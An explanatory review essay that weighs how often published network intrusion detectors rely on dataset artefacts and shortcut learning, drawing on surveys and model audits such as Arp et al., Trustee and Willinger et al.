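Any model trained on CIC-IDS-2017 could have used some of its artefacts, unless the developers removed the relevant fields. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) reported more than 2,300 citations of the paper that introduced the dataset. In January 2025, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) put the figure at 4,209. Citations measure use only roughly, since some papers cite a dataset to criticise it and others train several models on it.

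They also do not show which fields the developers kept. Catillo and colleagues say it is not rare for researchers to submit papers whose detectors use all the features without any critical thought, even where checking the IP address would expose the attacks, but they do not say how many papers do this. D'hooge and colleagues list 29 papers that use the destination port or similar fields, but do not give the total number of papers from which those 29 were drawn.

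In a larger review, *A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection*, Reddy and Kumar (2026) searched six databases for studies of intrusion detection in networks of internet-connected devices. They found 202 records and kept 91 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers (one figure caption gives 88). They argue that models often reach very high accuracy by learning artefacts of simple, repetitive or imbalanced datasets, but they did not test any models themselves.

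They do not say in how many of the 91 studies this happened. Their most detailed list of results covers 18 studies, 11 of which reported an accuracy of at least 99%. Shortcuts could produce such scores, but so could easy attacks or a dataset so imbalanced that accuracy means little.

Reddy and Kumar's own figures do not fit well with their argument that realistic data are harder. They scored datasets out of 100 for qualities such as realistic traffic and variety of attacks. Edge-IIoTset scored highest, with 89, yet the two listed studies that used it reported accuracies of 99.96% and 99.99%. NSL-KDD scored lowest, with 52, and the three studies that used it reported accuracies between 90.6% and 99.6%. Reddy and Kumar support their argument by citing accuracies of 85% to 92% on two datasets from water systems, but they list no study of either.

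Their scoring also has no criterion for whether a single field reveals the label. Hakim and colleagues' decision tree, trained on Edge-IIoTset, learned to rely on missing destination ports, a pattern that was rare in attacks on two other networks. A dataset with varied attacks and realistic protocols can therefore still contain a shortcut.

Many researchers never test a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train it, although this is the test most likely to reveal a shortcut. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reviews detectors that learn from only a few examples of each attack. None of the included studies ran this test, even though the review accepted only papers from well-ranked conferences and journals above a citation threshold. Skipping the test makes a shortcut harder to notice, but is not evidence that the models learned one.

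### Thirty papers from leading conferences

Arp and colleagues came closer to measuring how common the problem is in published work. They reviewed 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, published over ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. When a case remained unclear, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers' initial ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

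| Pitfall | Share of papers in which it was fully present | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 60% | 18 |
| Evaluation only in a laboratory | 47% | 14 |
| Spurious correlations | 20% | 6 |

The figure for sampling bias rises to 90% if papers in which it was partly present are included. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) quotes this higher figure, which is consistent with the lower one.

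Only the last row is about shortcuts. Sampling bias means that the data do not represent the real problem, which can happen without any artefact, and a laboratory evaluation may fail to reveal an artefact. The reviewers worked from the papers and their accompanying material and did not test all 30 models. When a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions, they often could not rule out spurious correlations and classified the case as unclear. The true share could therefore be higher than 20%.

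How well the figure applies to intrusion detection is also uncertain. Arp and colleagues chose the papers to represent many security topics, including malware and flaws in source code. Their follow-up experiments examined spurious correlations in three areas other than network traffic. Their network traffic experiment, which used Kitsune, was mainly about missing baselines and laboratory data. Even if they had drawn the 30 papers at random, six positive cases would be compatible with a true share between about 10% and 37%.

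Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings, and all of them accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. They thus broadly confirmed the general picture, though not necessarily the count for spurious correlations.

### Models that researchers took apart

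Someone has to examine a model itself to find out whether it uses an artefact. Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models with Trustee and found a fault in every one.

| Model's task | Training data | Inferred fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising VPN traffic | ISCX VPN-nonVPN | Shortcut learning |
| Identifying types of internet-connected device | UNSW-IoT | Likely shortcut learning |
| Detecting attacks from header bits (nPrintML) | CIC-IDS-2017 | Spurious correlations |
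| Detecting Heartbleed and other attacks | CIC-IDS-2017 | Failure on unfamiliar data |
| Detecting anomalies (Kitsune) | Recording of Mirai | Failure on unfamiliar data |
| Identifying operating systems (nPrintML) | CIC-IDS-2017 | Potential failure on unfamiliar data |
| Choosing the quality of streamed video | Mobile network measurements from Norway | Potential failure on unfamiliar data |

The seven-out-of-seven result is limited evidence of how common shortcut learning is in intrusion detection, because only three of these models are intrusion detectors and four of the seven verdicts are about unfamiliar data. A model can fail on unfamiliar data without having used an artefact. Kitsune's response to traffic volume is an example of such a failure.

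The detector built with nPrintML is the clearest case of shortcut learning among the three intrusion detectors, but Jacobs and colleagues did not directly test how much the original model relied on the TTL.

Willinger and colleagues later conducted what they call an "informal and ad-hoc survey", looking for networking papers whose results they could reproduce and whose models had F1 scores close to 1. They found eight, published between 2017 and 2023, with nine models in total. They judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to how the researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data.

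Jacobs and colleagues had already examined seven of the nine models. The two additions, ET-BERT and YaTC, classify encrypted traffic, so the survey adds no intrusion detectors. Willinger and colleagues also require more than the absence of shortcuts. They call a model credible only if it works in new settings and people understand how it decides and when it is likely to fail. A detector that had learned a genuine signature but was too complex to understand would not qualify.

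Three intrusion detectors are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Even if 63% of all detectors were sound, all three in a random sample would be faulty about one time in 20.

Other researchers, such as Nadeem et al. and Beltiukov et al., looked for shortcuts in models they had trained themselves. Their experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce models that rely on shortcuts, but they do not add to the count of published detectors that do so.

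### Attacks that can be found without a shortcut

Some detectors may score well because many attacks are easy to recognise. Roy and Minu's models found floods, scans and SQL injections from behaviour alone, and these three of the dataset's seven attack types make up 91% of its attack flows. High overall recall on this dataset therefore does not by itself suggest a shortcut.

The same study also found that deleting the host identifiers and retraining hardly changed the scores. This is the nearest thing to a negative finding, but the original models may still have used the identifiers.

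None of the seven models examined with Trustee, and none of the nine in Willinger and colleagues' survey, received a clean result. Such a result is unlikely with this method, which can show that a model is faulty but cannot prove that it is sound, even when the surrogate tree contains no suspicious conditions.

### How the choice of cases affects the count

Researchers can usually audit a model only if its code and data are public. The audited models may therefore come disproportionately from careful developers, who are more willing to share their work and perhaps less likely to overlook an obvious artefact. That would make the problem look rarer than it is. But Willinger and colleagues considered only models with nearly perfect scores, which would make the problem look more common than it is, since a shortcut is one way to get such a score. The surveys do not show which effect is stronger.

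The same few benchmarks also keep recurring. Three of the seven models that Jacobs and colleagues examined used CIC-IDS-2017, so flaws in that dataset can affect several results. Willinger and colleagues left out other papers that used it because including them would only have raised the number of models that lack credibility. This kept one dataset from dominating their list, but it also assumed that the excluded models would fail, when some might have relied on features that work elsewhere.

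All these figures describe academic research. Catillo and colleagues write that academic detectors seem to be used little or not at all in production networks, so we could learn little about the products companies run even from an accurate count of faulty papers. Vendors may train their detectors on customers' traffic, which could contain fewer laboratory artefacts but have less reliable labels. Outsiders can rarely check, because vendors seldom publish their models or training data.

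None of these surveys tested a random sample of intrusion detectors to see what they had learned. Arp and colleagues picked representative papers, Willinger and colleagues searched informally, and Reddy and Kumar searched systematically but ran no experiments. A random sample would have to include models without public code, which auditors would need to rebuild from their descriptions or obtain from the developers. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* gives an idea of the work involved, reporting that Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking the reproducibility of nearly 750 papers on AI in security, without examining which features the models used.
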